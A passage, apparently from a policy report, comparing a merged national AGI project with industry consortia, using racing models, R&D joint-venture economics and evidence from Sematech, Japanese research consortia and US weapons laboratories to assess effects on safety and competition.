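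### Seven safety features for a single project

One commenter suggested that people concerned about AI should plan how a single project would work instead of arguing about whether to have one. The president and a few advisers would probably decide whether to merge the labs, but they would delegate the details to officials who are easier to reach. Hastings-Woodhouse takes this approach. She assumes that the US government has put AGI development under its direct control, takes no position on whether it should, and uses interviews with experts to propose seven safety features:

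1. Information escalation: technical teams report dangerous capabilities to the project's leaders, the auditors and the risk monitors, with emergency channels and protection for dissenters and whistleblowers.
2. Pause protocols: development stops when risks pass set thresholds. Technical staff as well as leaders can start an emergency pause, and the project must make an affirmative safety case before each new stage.
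3. Board oversight: Congress gives a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or reject key decisions, especially about training new models and giving AI systems more permissions.
4. Audit and risk monitoring: internal auditors examine how the project manages risk, and a separate team estimates the probability of catastrophe at every checkpoint.
5. A geopolitics division: specialists track rival countries' progress and prepare for events such as threats of military action, stolen weights or an attempt to seize power from within.
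6. A verification project: engineers develop ways to check whether countries are obeying a future agreement to limit AI, possibly through controls built into the chips.
7. An automated research plan: the board sets limits on what AI systems may do in research, oversight increases as they speed it up, and the project directs some of their work towards safety.

Hastings-Woodhouse describes the reporting system in the most detail. Teams would report at regular intervals, perhaps quarterly, whenever a model showed a capability on a prepared list, and each time the project increased its "effective compute" by a set factor. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms, so it tracks a model's likely ability better than computing power alone. At the time, OpenAI's safety framework required an evaluation at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and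 Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. If the project used these intervals for reporting, a 64-fold increase would produce six reports under OpenAI's rule, three under Anthropic's and two under Google DeepMind's. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the threshold for reporting a danger to be well below the one for a pause, so that leaders have time to act.

For emergencies, she points to CRITIC, a system the US government set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, it cut the time such intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who disagreed with a safety decision would have a channel that had to resolve the dispute, not merely record it, and they could stay anonymous by having a representative speak for them. She would also give each line of safety research its own team, to preserve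 different approaches within one organisation.

A merged project could use these features more effectively, because one decision to pause would stop all domestic frontier training. In a consortium, the same decision would bind only the members that had accepted the board's authority. But most of the features do not require a merger. Congress could give a similar board power over separate labs, and outside auditors could estimate each lab's risks. Most of the features also depend on the board, which would have to refuse a training run that the president wanted.

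Hastings-Woodhouse also explains how a government might create such a project without buying the labs. The Defense Production Act, read literally, appears to let the president control the distribution of materials and services needed for national defence. The government could in effect ban frontier training anywhere else by reserving the necessary computing power for its own project. She notes that whether this is feasible is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

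### One body for pre-training, many sellers

The compromise from the discussion of Davidson and Hadshar's post would split the work between one restricted body for pre-training and several companies selling its models. Only this "Pre-Training Project" could increase the effective compute used in pre-training. Beyond that, it could do only the further training that its work and safety tests required, and outsiders would monitor it closely. The companies would fine-tune the models (train them further for particular purposes), build the software that lets the models use tools, and test them for specific uses.

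| | Separate labs under a training veto | One pre-training body, many sellers | Full merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pre-trains frontier models | Each lab | One restricted body | The merged project |
| Who adapts and sells them | Each lab | More than five companies | The project, or companies it admits |
| What domestic rivals can still race over | Permission to train, methods and customers | Adapting the models and winning customers | Nothing, apart from rivalry between teams |
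| Who can pre-train a replacement if one organisation fails | The other labs | Nobody, until the rules change | Nobody |

Under these limits, the central body could not charge customers monopoly prices, bias its products towards its own interests or spend its profits on political lobbying. The proposal does not address racing between countries.

The central body would also need a way to pay for pre-training. If a new model cost $200 billion and five companies split the bill equally, each would pay $40 billion before it had sold anything. Charging a high price for access to the model would keep out smaller sellers, while a low price would leave taxpayers to cover the difference. Because every company would depend on the same supplier, whoever set the price would have considerable influence over the industry.

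The race may also continue after pre-training. Companies can make a model considerably more capable through later training, such as by rewarding it for solving hard problems, and they would have the same commercial reasons to do this quickly. The central body would have to restrict later training too, or test the adapted models again before release. Either measure would extend its authority into the part of the industry that the design leaves to competition.

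The body's own use of AI is a harder problem. The proposal lets it build AI agents that do AI research, so it could have powerful automated researchers before any company did. It could then use them to improve its models further, and a ban on selling products or paying for advertisements would do little to limit this. The companies that depended on it might not know how far ahead it was.

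## How membership changes the incentive to race

Joining a consortium can change how far ahead a lab is, how much it loses if a rival wins, and how much it knows about the other labs. All three affect how careful the lab can be without too much risk of losing. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman worked out these effects in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), using a model of a single race that one team wins.

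### The race model

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing one. The losers' safety levels don't affect that chance.

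Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 whoever causes it, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity towards that rival. A team with zero enmity does not mind who wins, while a team with enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. For a company, enmity may simply be the profit lost by coming second, without any hostility towards the rival.

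Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own choice. They suggest that real teams might reach it gradually, through a race to the bottom.

### Two labs that know each other's strength

Suppose lab A is ahead of lab B by a lead of Δ, and both know it. A chooses a safety level of s. To overtake A, B must make up the lead by taking fewer precautions, so its own safety level has to be just below s − Δ. B compares two payoffs:

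- If B stays behind, A succeeds with probability s, which is worth s × (1 − e) to B.
- If B overtakes, it succeeds with a probability of almost s − Δ, and its own success is worth 1, so its payoff is almost s − Δ.

B stays behind as long as s × (1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. A wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for the leading team.

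With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the winner's safety is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, which means a 75 percent chance of disaster. If A chose a safety level of 0.5 instead, B would get 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 by staying behind and almost 0.30 by overtaking, so it would overtake. At 0.25, B gets 0.05 either way and has no reason to overtake.

### Sharing benefits and sharing research

A consortium could reduce enmity by making its members share the benefits of success. In the example, the winner gets 1 and the loser 0.2. If the winner must give the loser a quarter of its gain, it keeps 0.75 and the loser has 0.45. The loser now gets 60 percent as much as the winner, so enmity falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The winner can then choose a safety level of 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. This works only if both labs expect the winner to hand over the share, even though by then it may be the most powerful company in the world.

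Sharing research can undo this improvement. If the weaker lab learns enough from the stronger one to halve the lead, safety falls back to 0.1/0.4 = 0.25.

| Arrangement | Lead | Enmity | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate labs | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Shared benefits | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Shared benefits and research | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Shared research only | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 87.5% |

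Membership therefore makes the race safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead. Armstrong and colleagues recommend sharing technologies or discoveries as one way to build trust and reduce enmity. By their formula, this sharing is dangerous if it mainly helps the second-placed team catch up.

Suppose the labs instead pool safety techniques that halve the time precautions take, so that a team's score becomes c − 0.5s. To make up a lead of 0.2, B must cut its safety by 0.4 instead of 0.2, which makes overtaking much riskier. The leader's safety doubles from 0.25 to 0.5, with no change in lead or enmity. This small extension of the model supports pooling safety research first, at least where the labs can separate it from research that makes models more capable.

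### More teams, or one team and a foreign rival

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous because it brings the top two closer in capability. Armstrong and colleagues model each team's capability as a random draw between 0 and µ. On average, n random points divide this range into n + 1 equal gaps, so the top team's expected lead over the second is µ/(n + 1). When µ is 1, the expected lead is 0.33 with two teams, 0.25 with three and 0.17 with five. If enmity is also 1, the winner's average safety equals the expected lead, so the chance of disaster rises from 67 percent with two teams to 75 percent with three and 83 percent with five.

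A consortium leaves the number of teams unchanged, while a merger reduces it. If every team in the world joined one project, nobody could overtake it, so it would choose complete safety. A national merger leaves foreign rivals in the race, and its effect on racing depends on how close those rivals are.

Suppose two American labs have capabilities of 1.0 and 0.9, and a foreign lab has 0.7. The second American lab's enmity towards the leader is 0.4, and the foreign lab's is 0.9. (Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the calculation for two labs works for each pursuer separately.) The domestic rival limits the leader's safety to 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, and the foreign one limits it to 0.3/0.9 = 0.33, so the leader chooses the lower limit, 0.25. Merging the American labs removes the domestic limit and raises safety to 0.33. If pooling their talent also raised the merged project's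 capability to 1.1, safety would reach 0.44.

Now suppose the foreign lab's capability is 0.9. That limits the leader to 0.1/0.9 = 0.11, whether or not the American labs merge. The merger helps only if pooling increases the lead over the foreign lab, so the case for it depends partly on the size of the American lead over China.

A consortium that could enforce a safety level on every member would have the same effect as the merger in the first example. The second American lab could no longer overtake the leader by cutting its precautions, so only the foreign lab would limit the leader's safety level, again to 0.33. A research pool without that authority would leave the limit set by the second American lab in place, and might lower it by shrinking the leader's lead.

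### What the labs know about each other

Members of a working consortium would probably learn a good deal about one another's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that such knowledge can increase the danger. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster with two teams:

| What each team knows | Enmity 1, capabilities from 0 to 2 | Enmity 0.5, capabilities from 0 to 0.5 |
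|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% | 67% |

Teams are safest in both columns when they don't know any team's capability, including their own. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak, so a disaster is most likely when even the winner is weak. When everyone's capability is public, a strong leader also takes risks if the next team is close behind. Making capabilities public is more dangerous than keeping them private in the first column, but safer in the second, where enmity is lower and risk-taking counts for more than skill.

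Private knowledge also creates an exception to the rule that more teams raise the risk of disaster. With enmity of 0.5 and capabilities from 0 to 6, the chance of disaster is about 2.1 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

These results depend on the team with the higher score always winning. When luck matters more, openness can be safer, because teams that discover a wide gap between them compete less. The results also cover only knowledge of capability. They don't address a consortium that tells its members whether each lab has completed its safety tests without revealing how strong its AI models are.

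### The economics of joint research

Economists have studied how membership changes the amount of research firms do, which the race model leaves out. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, modelled two firms that first choose how much research to do and then compete to sell the same product. Research lowers a firm's cost of making each unit, and a share β of that benefit, the spillover, also reaches the rival without payment. If the original unit cost is A, firm 1 can produce at A − x₁ − βx₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the two firms' research efforts. The cost of research rises with the square of the effort.

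Let D be the difference between the highest price any buyer would pay and the original unit cost, b the steepness of the demand curve, and γ the steepness of research costs. Each firm's research is then:

- D(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)] if the firms decide separately
- D(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²] if they decide jointly to maximise their combined profit

The joint figure is larger when 1 + β exceeds 2 − β, which happens when the spillover β is above 0.5. One firm's research hurts the other firm by strengthening a competitor, but also helps it through the spillover, and above 0.5 the help is greater than the harm. A firm deciding alone ignores both effects. Firms deciding together count them, so they do more research than they would separately when the spillover is above 0.5, and less when it is below.

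Sharing research results and deciding on research together can have opposite effects. Kamien, Muller and Zang (1992), in *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels*, found that firms make less technological progress and charge higher prices if they form a joint venture but keep competing in their research decisions. Each member can wait for the others' results, and its own discoveries also help its competitors. When members also set research effort together, the combined benefit to consumers and producers is highest in most of the cases they studied.

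The 1988 equations give the same contrast. The table below uses D = 100, b = 1 and γ = 2, and starts from a spillover of 0.2. Full sharing means a spillover of 1. In an erratum, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) associate this level with perfect communication, for example in integrated laboratories.

| Design | Spillover | Research by each firm | Fall in unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate decisions, no added sharing | 0.2 | 26 | 32 |
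| Joint decisions, no added sharing | 0.2 | 16 | 19 |
| Separate decisions, full sharing | 1 | 14 | 29 |
| Joint decisions, full sharing | 1 | 40 | 80 |
| One owner for research and sales | 1 | 50 | 100 |

Total research falls when firms share everything but set their own budgets, and when they set budgets together but share little. It rises considerably when they share everything and set budgets together, and rises further when they fully merge. The exact figures depend on the chosen values. The erratum corrects the original ranking for small spillovers, where separate firms do the most research of the private arrangements.

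Companies have a commercial reason to choose one of the faster designs. Kamien and Zang (1993), in *Competing Research Joint Ventures*, cite an earlier finding that firms which share everything and coordinate their investments earn higher profits and charge lower prices than firms that do only one of these or neither. If the same logic held for AI labs, they would favor the kind of consortium that speeds up development most, and consumers would have no obvious reason to object.

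The Genesis Mission Consortium fits none of the designs neatly. Its members share some scientific work, set their own budgets and keep most of their commercial research private. The model in *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* is closer, since its firms run shared and private research at the same time. Information exchanged for the shared work also makes the firms' private research more productive, so the two kinds reinforce each other. In the two-firm version, shared research makes up between 20 and 80 percent of the total, and its share is larger when spillovers are high. By this reasoning, pooling scientific work could speed up the members' own model development even if they never shared a training method directly. The history of earlier consortia can help show how strong such effects are in practice.

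### Faster progress without racing

A consortium could help its labs collectively produce more capable models faster without increasing racing. Racing here means only the haste and corner-cutting that fear of a rival adds. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) similarly defines it as development driven mainly by the goal of reaching AGI before others.

Suppose two labs would each spend ten months developing a model and three months testing it if they had no competitor. The table shows what might happen if pooled research cut development to six months.

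| | Months of development | Months of testing | Months until release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate labs, no racing | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Separate labs, racing | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Pooled research, no racing | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Pooled research, racing | 6 | 1 | 7 |

The consortium in the third row releases its model two months earlier than the racing labs in the second row, but takes every precaution it would take without a rival. Government subsidies and better chips can also speed up labs without making them race.

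Faster progress can still be dangerous. Three months of testing may be enough to find a model's immediate faults, but outside researchers, regulators and the public also need time to adjust, and the consortium gives them four months less than unhurried separate labs would. The third row might satisfy a government that wants less racing, but it would not satisfy one that wants pacing, which means deliberately slowing development so that safety work can keep up.

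The models of joint ventures can't settle which is better for AI, because research in them only makes products cheaper and can't cause a catastrophe. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin conclude that every private arrangement does too little research. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) does include a catastrophe, and its firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. In its model, when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, which makes catastrophe more likely. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

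If a consortium gives its members computing power, the effect on safety depends on how many firms are competing. In the model, extra resources always bring AGI sooner. With few firms, they can also make it safer because each firm has more to devote to precautions, but with many firms they raise the risk. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore see some merit in reducing the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. They also find that a public project that put safety first could make private competitors more cautious, without the need to merge them.

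### Repeated play and verification

*Racing to the Precipice* describes a single race in which nobody checks whether the teams keep their promises, no regulator can punish them, and the leader cannot use its AI to extend its lead. Each omission matters for a consortium, whose members would deal with one another for years.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the usual argument for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. They reject this argument, partly because they think racing adds more risk than its supporters admit, and they use the numbers only to rank the outcomes. The same numbers can still be used to show how repeating the game changes the incentive to race.

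Suppose two labs compete in repeated rounds, and each will hold back until the other races, then race forever. Let p be the chance that there is another round. A lab that holds back gets 3 each round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − p). A lab that races gets 4 once and 2 in every later round, for an expected total of 4 + 2p/(1 − p). Holding back is at least as good when p is 0.5 or more. If the other lab takes an extra round to notice the breach, the lab that races gets 4 twice, and p has to be at least 0.71. Slow detection makes restraint harder to sustain, even between labs that expect to compete for a long time. A consortium could help by letting members see breaches sooner.

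A regulator can change the payoffs directly. A fine of more than 1 makes racing against a restrained rival worth less than the 3 a lab gets when both hold back, so neither lab has a reason to break an agreement first. But if each lab expects the other to race, holding back gets it 0, so the fine must be more than 2 before restraint is the better choice whatever the other lab does.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change their speed of development at any moment, to any level between a complete pause and full speed. Safety advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' full speed. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk grows as the gap widens.

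In one model, firms show restraint by racing up to the safety threshold and then advancing together at the speed of safety. If one firm falls behind, it races to catch up, while the leader stops at a chosen distance above the threshold. This pacing needs no outside enforcement if the risk is high enough. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate levels, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and at high levels racing is no longer an equilibrium.

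Suppose profits grow by 10 percent a year when both firms develop at full speed, and safety advances at 60 percent of that speed. Pacing development to match safety then lowers profit growth by 4 percentage points, to 6 percent a year. Firms that are level with each other and with the safety threshold would both be better off pacing if racing exposed them to a disaster risk equivalent to more than 4 percent a year. Even then, either firm might cheat, because it might do better by running ahead alone. Pacing is easier when safety advances faster and firms are more patient.

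A consortium without formal powers could be most useful in the intermediate range of risk. If each lab would hold back as long as it expected the other to do so, regular meetings and a published timetable might be enough to create that expectation. They would not be enough at low levels of risk.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms keep new capabilities hidden until they deploy them, because the longer the delay, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival responds. This is consistent with the finding that information makes a race more dangerous, because that finding concerns a single race, where labs can use information only to decide how much risk to take. Labs in a continuing relationship can also use it to detect cheating and respond. Openness is therefore more likely to help a consortium that has an agreement to protect than one that only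 lets competitors compare their progress.

### Whether a shared disaster deters anyone

Formal models differ on how far the fear of catastrophe restrains the labs. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it doesn't restrain them at all. A disaster harms everyone regardless of who causes it, so the harm, however large, cancels out when a player compares moving first with letting the rival move first.

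This result holds only if one lab's restraint does little to make the world safer, because its rival will take the same risk anyway. Fudenberg and Koh reach a different result because a pause by one firm can lead the other to pause, which reduces the danger to both. A consortium could bring real labs closer to that situation by making each member's restraint conditional on the others'.

Even a foreign rival may prefer restraint if winning isn't worth very much. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that can each observe a moratorium or race. Observing the moratorium has a safety level of 1, and racing has a safety level of 0.85. If the winner is safe, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. If W is 0.1 and one country observes the moratorium, the other gets at least 0.9 by doing the same, even if it loses, and at most 0.85 by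 racing. If W is 0.9, a country that expects to lose may gain a lot by racing. W has much the same role as enmity in the earlier model.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game of this kind, in which a safe move advances a company by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5. Over the average race of nine rounds, a company that always plays safe advances 9 steps, while one that never does advances 13.5. Every unsafe move raises the chance that the company loses everything it has earned.

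If real labs behaved like these participants, helping the weaker members keep up might make those members more careful, whereas in the race model it makes the leader less careful. But an unsafe company in the second game endangers only its own winnings, and players in a short game have far less at stake than a lab's managers. The experiments are reasonable evidence that being behind encourages risk-taking, but they are a poor basis for estimating how much.

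### Self-improving AI and a common rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds recursive self-improvement. The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. By the end of this period, the same computing power produces research ten times as fast as at the start. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A lab that finishes early is more likely to win the largest commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any lab destroys what all of them stood to gain.

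Safety knowledge accumulates over time, so if the labs move slowly, they understand the dangers better when they reach each level of capability. In the main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent if they move at full speed.

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
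| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs, prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule is the research share that would maximise the labs' joint payoff. Gan compares the arrangements by how much an extra month's delay must reduce the risk before the labs will accept it. Under the common rule, the delay must reduce the risk by 0.25 percent, which only compensates the labs for waiting longer for the payoff. Three racing labs require about 8.3 percent. Each lab ignores the danger it imposes on the other two, which adds 0.5 points, and fears losing the prize, which adds 7.5. Neither addition applies to a single lab, so a merged project without outside rivals would choose the same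 pace as separate labs under the common rule.

One lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule for all three. If one lab adopts the rule's slow pace on its own, the other two reduce their research only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, about a quarter of the improvement the common rule would bring. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that a credible commitment by one firm leads others to slow down. In Gan's model, the others' response depends on how large the prize is compared with what every surviving lab keeps, and they may speed up if the prize is small.

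Safety measures without a limit on speed are also partly self-defeating. If every lab raised safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the racing labs would respond by raising capability research to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 54 percent, or to 4 percent if a common rule also limited the labs' speed. Gan concludes that the audits in the White House accord of September 2026 could lower the risk but would not slow the race.

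In this model, if every lab immediately published everything it learned about capabilities, the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead and each would bear the full danger created by its own research. In the race model, by contrast, a smaller lead makes the winner less safe. Both results can hold if partial sharing narrows the lead while complete sharing prevents any lab from gaining one. A consortium that publishes findings after a delay, or lets members keep their best methods private, would preserve some of the race. Complete sharing would also help foreign labs, which Gan leaves out.

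The figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the contest so that three labs spend half their computing power on capability research. If the chance of catastrophe were 25 percent, a common rule would still reduce it to about 4 percent, but competition for the prize would explain less of the difference. Below about 12 percent, no strength of contest makes labs spend half their computing power on capability research. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, although, unlike the model, they do not assume a full-speed takeoff. The benefit of delay also depends on safety research making progress in the meantime. If it made none, a slower pace would only prolong people's exposure to dangerous systems, so racing labs would not choose it and a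 common rule would not require it.

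## What earlier consortia and rival state laboratories did to competition

In economic theory, a consortium can make its members compete less or harder, depending on what they share and who sets their budgets. Past cases provide some evidence. American and Japanese companies pooled research with government help in the 1980s and 1990s, and economists have measured how this affected their spending, inventions and markets. The US government pursued several competing methods within the Manhattan Project, and it has had two competing nuclear weapons laboratories since 1952.

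### Sematech

In 1987, as Japanese producers were taking more of the world chip market, 14 American chipmakers formed Sematech, a consortium to improve manufacturing technology. Its members included Intel, IBM, Motorola and Texas Instruments. The Defense Department paid just under half of Sematech's budget of roughly $200 million a year. Each member contributed 1 percent of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Members also lent about 220 of the 400 technical employees at the consortium's site in Austin, Texas.

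Sematech worked on the tools and methods of production, such as testing new equipment, reducing defects and etching narrower circuit lines onto silicon. Its members did not share their chips. Sematech designed no semiconductors, its by-laws barred it from selling them, and each member could spend what it liked on its own research.

Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, tested two explanations of what such a consortium does. If it commits its members to research that each would rather leave to the others, their total spending should rise, by at most about $100 million a year. Their spending should fall if the consortium instead spares them from paying separately for the same experiments.

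One study used financial data from 71 American chip companies between 1970 and 1993 to estimate how membership in the Sematech consortium affected research spending as a share of sales. After accounting for lasting differences between companies, each company's age and past spending, and conditions in each year, it found that membership lowered the share by between 1.0 and 1.8 percentage points. At a middle figure of 1.4 points, members would have spent 12 percent of sales on research in 1991 without Sematech, instead of 10.6 percent, a difference of about $300 million. Since Sematech's budget was about $200 million, each pooled dollar seems to have replaced at least $1.50 of the companies' own research.

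"Cut" here means that spending rose less than it otherwise would have. Members' average research spending rose from 10.5 to 11.4 percent of sales after Sematech opened, while other companies' rose from 7.4 to 11.3 percent. If Sematech had prompted outsiders to spend more, this method would count the difference as a cut by the members. The sample also includes only six of the 14 founders. *SEMATECH Revisited*, a later review of the evidence, calls the effect small and only marginally statistically significant. But the estimates for research relative to sales are more than two and a half times their standard errors, so the small number of members in the sample is a better reason for caution.

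Lower research spending doesn't show that the chipmakers competed less. They still designed chips separately and sold them to the same customers, and they may have learned just as much from fewer experiments. The evidence from profits is less clear. Members' return on sales rose 5 to 7 percentage points more than non-members', several times what they saved on research. Irwin and Klenow consider this broadly consistent with the savings, but something else must have contributed, possibly the market's shift from memory chips to microprocessors, since Intel was a member.

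Companies competed over who would benefit from Sematech. At first, an equipment maker that developed a product with the consortium's help could not sell it to non-members for a year. Non-members and equipment makers protested, and Sematech suspended the rule in 1991, although members could still get new equipment six to nine months early. Smaller companies such as Cypress Semiconductor complained that they couldn't afford the fees or spare their best engineers.

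Members could leave Sematech after giving two years' notice, and three left in 1992 and 1993. They objected that it had turned from developing processes for advanced chips to giving money to equipment makers. Projects with those suppliers took about $130 million of its $233 million budget in 1991, up from less than $30 million two years earlier. Members had fewer commercial secrets to protect in this work, but it was worth less to some of them.

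### Japanese consortia

Branstetter and Sakakibara (1998), in *Japanese Research Consortia*, found that companies in Japan's government-sponsored consortia often spent more on research and got more out of it. In an earlier version of the study, they attributed part of the effect to knowledge passing between members.

Sematech and the Japanese consortia pooled different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Sematech tested equipment that each member would otherwise have had to test itself, so one experiment could replace several. Japanese officials tried to bring together companies with complementary skills, often ones that did not sell competing products. Learning from a partner in another field can make a company's own research more productive, and so worth expanding. The studies also made different comparisons. Irwin and Klenow compared members of one consortium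 with outsiders, while Branstetter and Sakakibara looked at how often companies joined any of a large number of consortia.

In *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (2002), Branstetter and Sakakibara next studied why some consortia did better than others, using about 145 that began between 1980 and 1992. They counted each member company's patents in the consortium's technologies before, during and after the project, and compared the counts with those of similar companies that had stayed out. Members' patenting increased more. In the strictest comparison, which allowed for fixed differences between companies and projects, the gain was only about 5 percent.

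The study measured competition between consortium members by counting how many of 591 product markets each pair of companies shared, and technological similarity by comparing the companies' patents. Its estimates imply that a consortium with one standard deviation more market overlap than another had about 8 percent less growth in American patents. A consortium with one standard deviation more technological similarity had about 14 percent more growth.

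The finding on technology held up in every reported test, but the finding on competition did not. After controlling for fixed differences between companies and between consortia, the estimated effect of market overlap was still negative but not statistically distinguishable from zero. In a smaller sample with survey data, the estimate was positive but also indistinguishable from zero. So there is only weak evidence that consortia of direct competitors produce less. Frontier AI labs would score high on both measures, because they use similar technology and sell to the same customers.

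The survey asked research managers how their projects were organised. Consortia whose research was one standard deviation more basic had 33 to 38 percent more growth in patents. Having a central laboratory and tight management made no detectable difference. This is some evidence against the idea that research has to be centralised to succeed, but it doesn't test the effect of a merger, because even the most centralised projects left their members as separate businesses.

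Members also competed while cooperating. When a company thought the technology had commercial promise, it often ran its own parallel programme to bring a product to market once the consortium ended. In many projects, the government assigned patents from the joint research to the consortium instead of to the companies. Members' advantage in patenting over other companies levelled off or shrank between the fourth and eighth years, when most projects were ending, and then grew sharply. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that companies held back useful discoveries until they could patent them in their own names. They acknowledge another possible reason, that the companies needed time to build what they had learned into their own research.

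An AI lab could likewise send capable staff to a shared project, follow every rule on what the project produces, and keep its most promising ideas for a model it is training elsewhere. Counting the hours or computing power each member contributes would not reveal this.

### Research ventures and collusion

Cooperation in research may also weaken competition for customers. Companies that meet regularly to plan experiments can also discuss prices, and a joint project gives each something to withhold if another breaks an agreement. *Collusion through Joint R&D* (Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts, 2010) looked for signs of this among the 785 American research ventures that registered between 1985 and 1999 under a law that gave them milder antitrust treatment.

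They had no reliable data on prices, so they used market shares. Companies that collude sell less in order to raise prices, and some of their customers go to outsiders. Companies that cut their costs through joint research can charge less and win customers from outsiders. A fall in members' market share therefore suggests that collusion outweighed any savings. Their results, added up over three years, were:

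| A company's partners in research ventures | Change in its market share, in percentage points | Statistical strength |
|---|---|---|
| No direct competitors | +3.4 | Significant at the 5 percent level |
| At least one direct competitor | −0.2 | Not significant |
| A small share of its competitors | +0.4 | Not significant |
| A medium share of its competitors | −0.9 | Significant only at the 10 percent level |
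| A large share of its competitors | −2.8 | Significant at the 5 percent level |

Joint research between direct competitors thus had little effect on average, and signs of collusion appeared only when a company was linked to many of them. Duso and colleagues put the threshold at about 18 percent of a company's direct competitors. A company could reach that share without joining any very large venture. In 1999 the oil company Chevron was linked to 9 of its 31 competitors through various ventures, but never to more than 5 through the same one. The journal version, *Collusion Through Joint R&D* (2014), again reports robust evidence about large networks.

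Large groups might lose market share simply because they are hard to manage. To check this, Duso and colleagues looked at companies with many research partners that were not competitors, and found that these companies gained market share. They assume that groups of competitors are no harder to manage than other groups. That is debatable, because competitors have more to hide from each other and more reason to let others do the work. The evidence for collusion is suggestive but indirect.

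In an industry with five frontier labs, a consortium of three would link each member to two of its four competitors, or 50 percent. That is far above the estimated danger point, but the estimate comes from industries with a median of 34 companies and may not apply to one with five.

The three sets of results are compatible because they concern different kinds of competition. Chipmakers could save money by avoiding duplicate experiments and still compete for customers, while members of large research networks could invent more and compete less on price. None of the studies measured whether companies rushed or skipped safety checks. Weaker price competition could raise prices for customers but also reduce the pressure to release a model early.

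### Why the United States founded a second weapons laboratory

Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the first atomic bombs, had no domestic competitor until September 1952, when a second weapons laboratory opened at Livermore, California. In the traditional account, the physicist Edward Teller thought Los Alamos was developing the hydrogen bomb too slowly. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, resisted a second laboratory. Teller took his case to Congress and the Defense Department, and by the spring of 1952 he had so many allies that the commission gave in.

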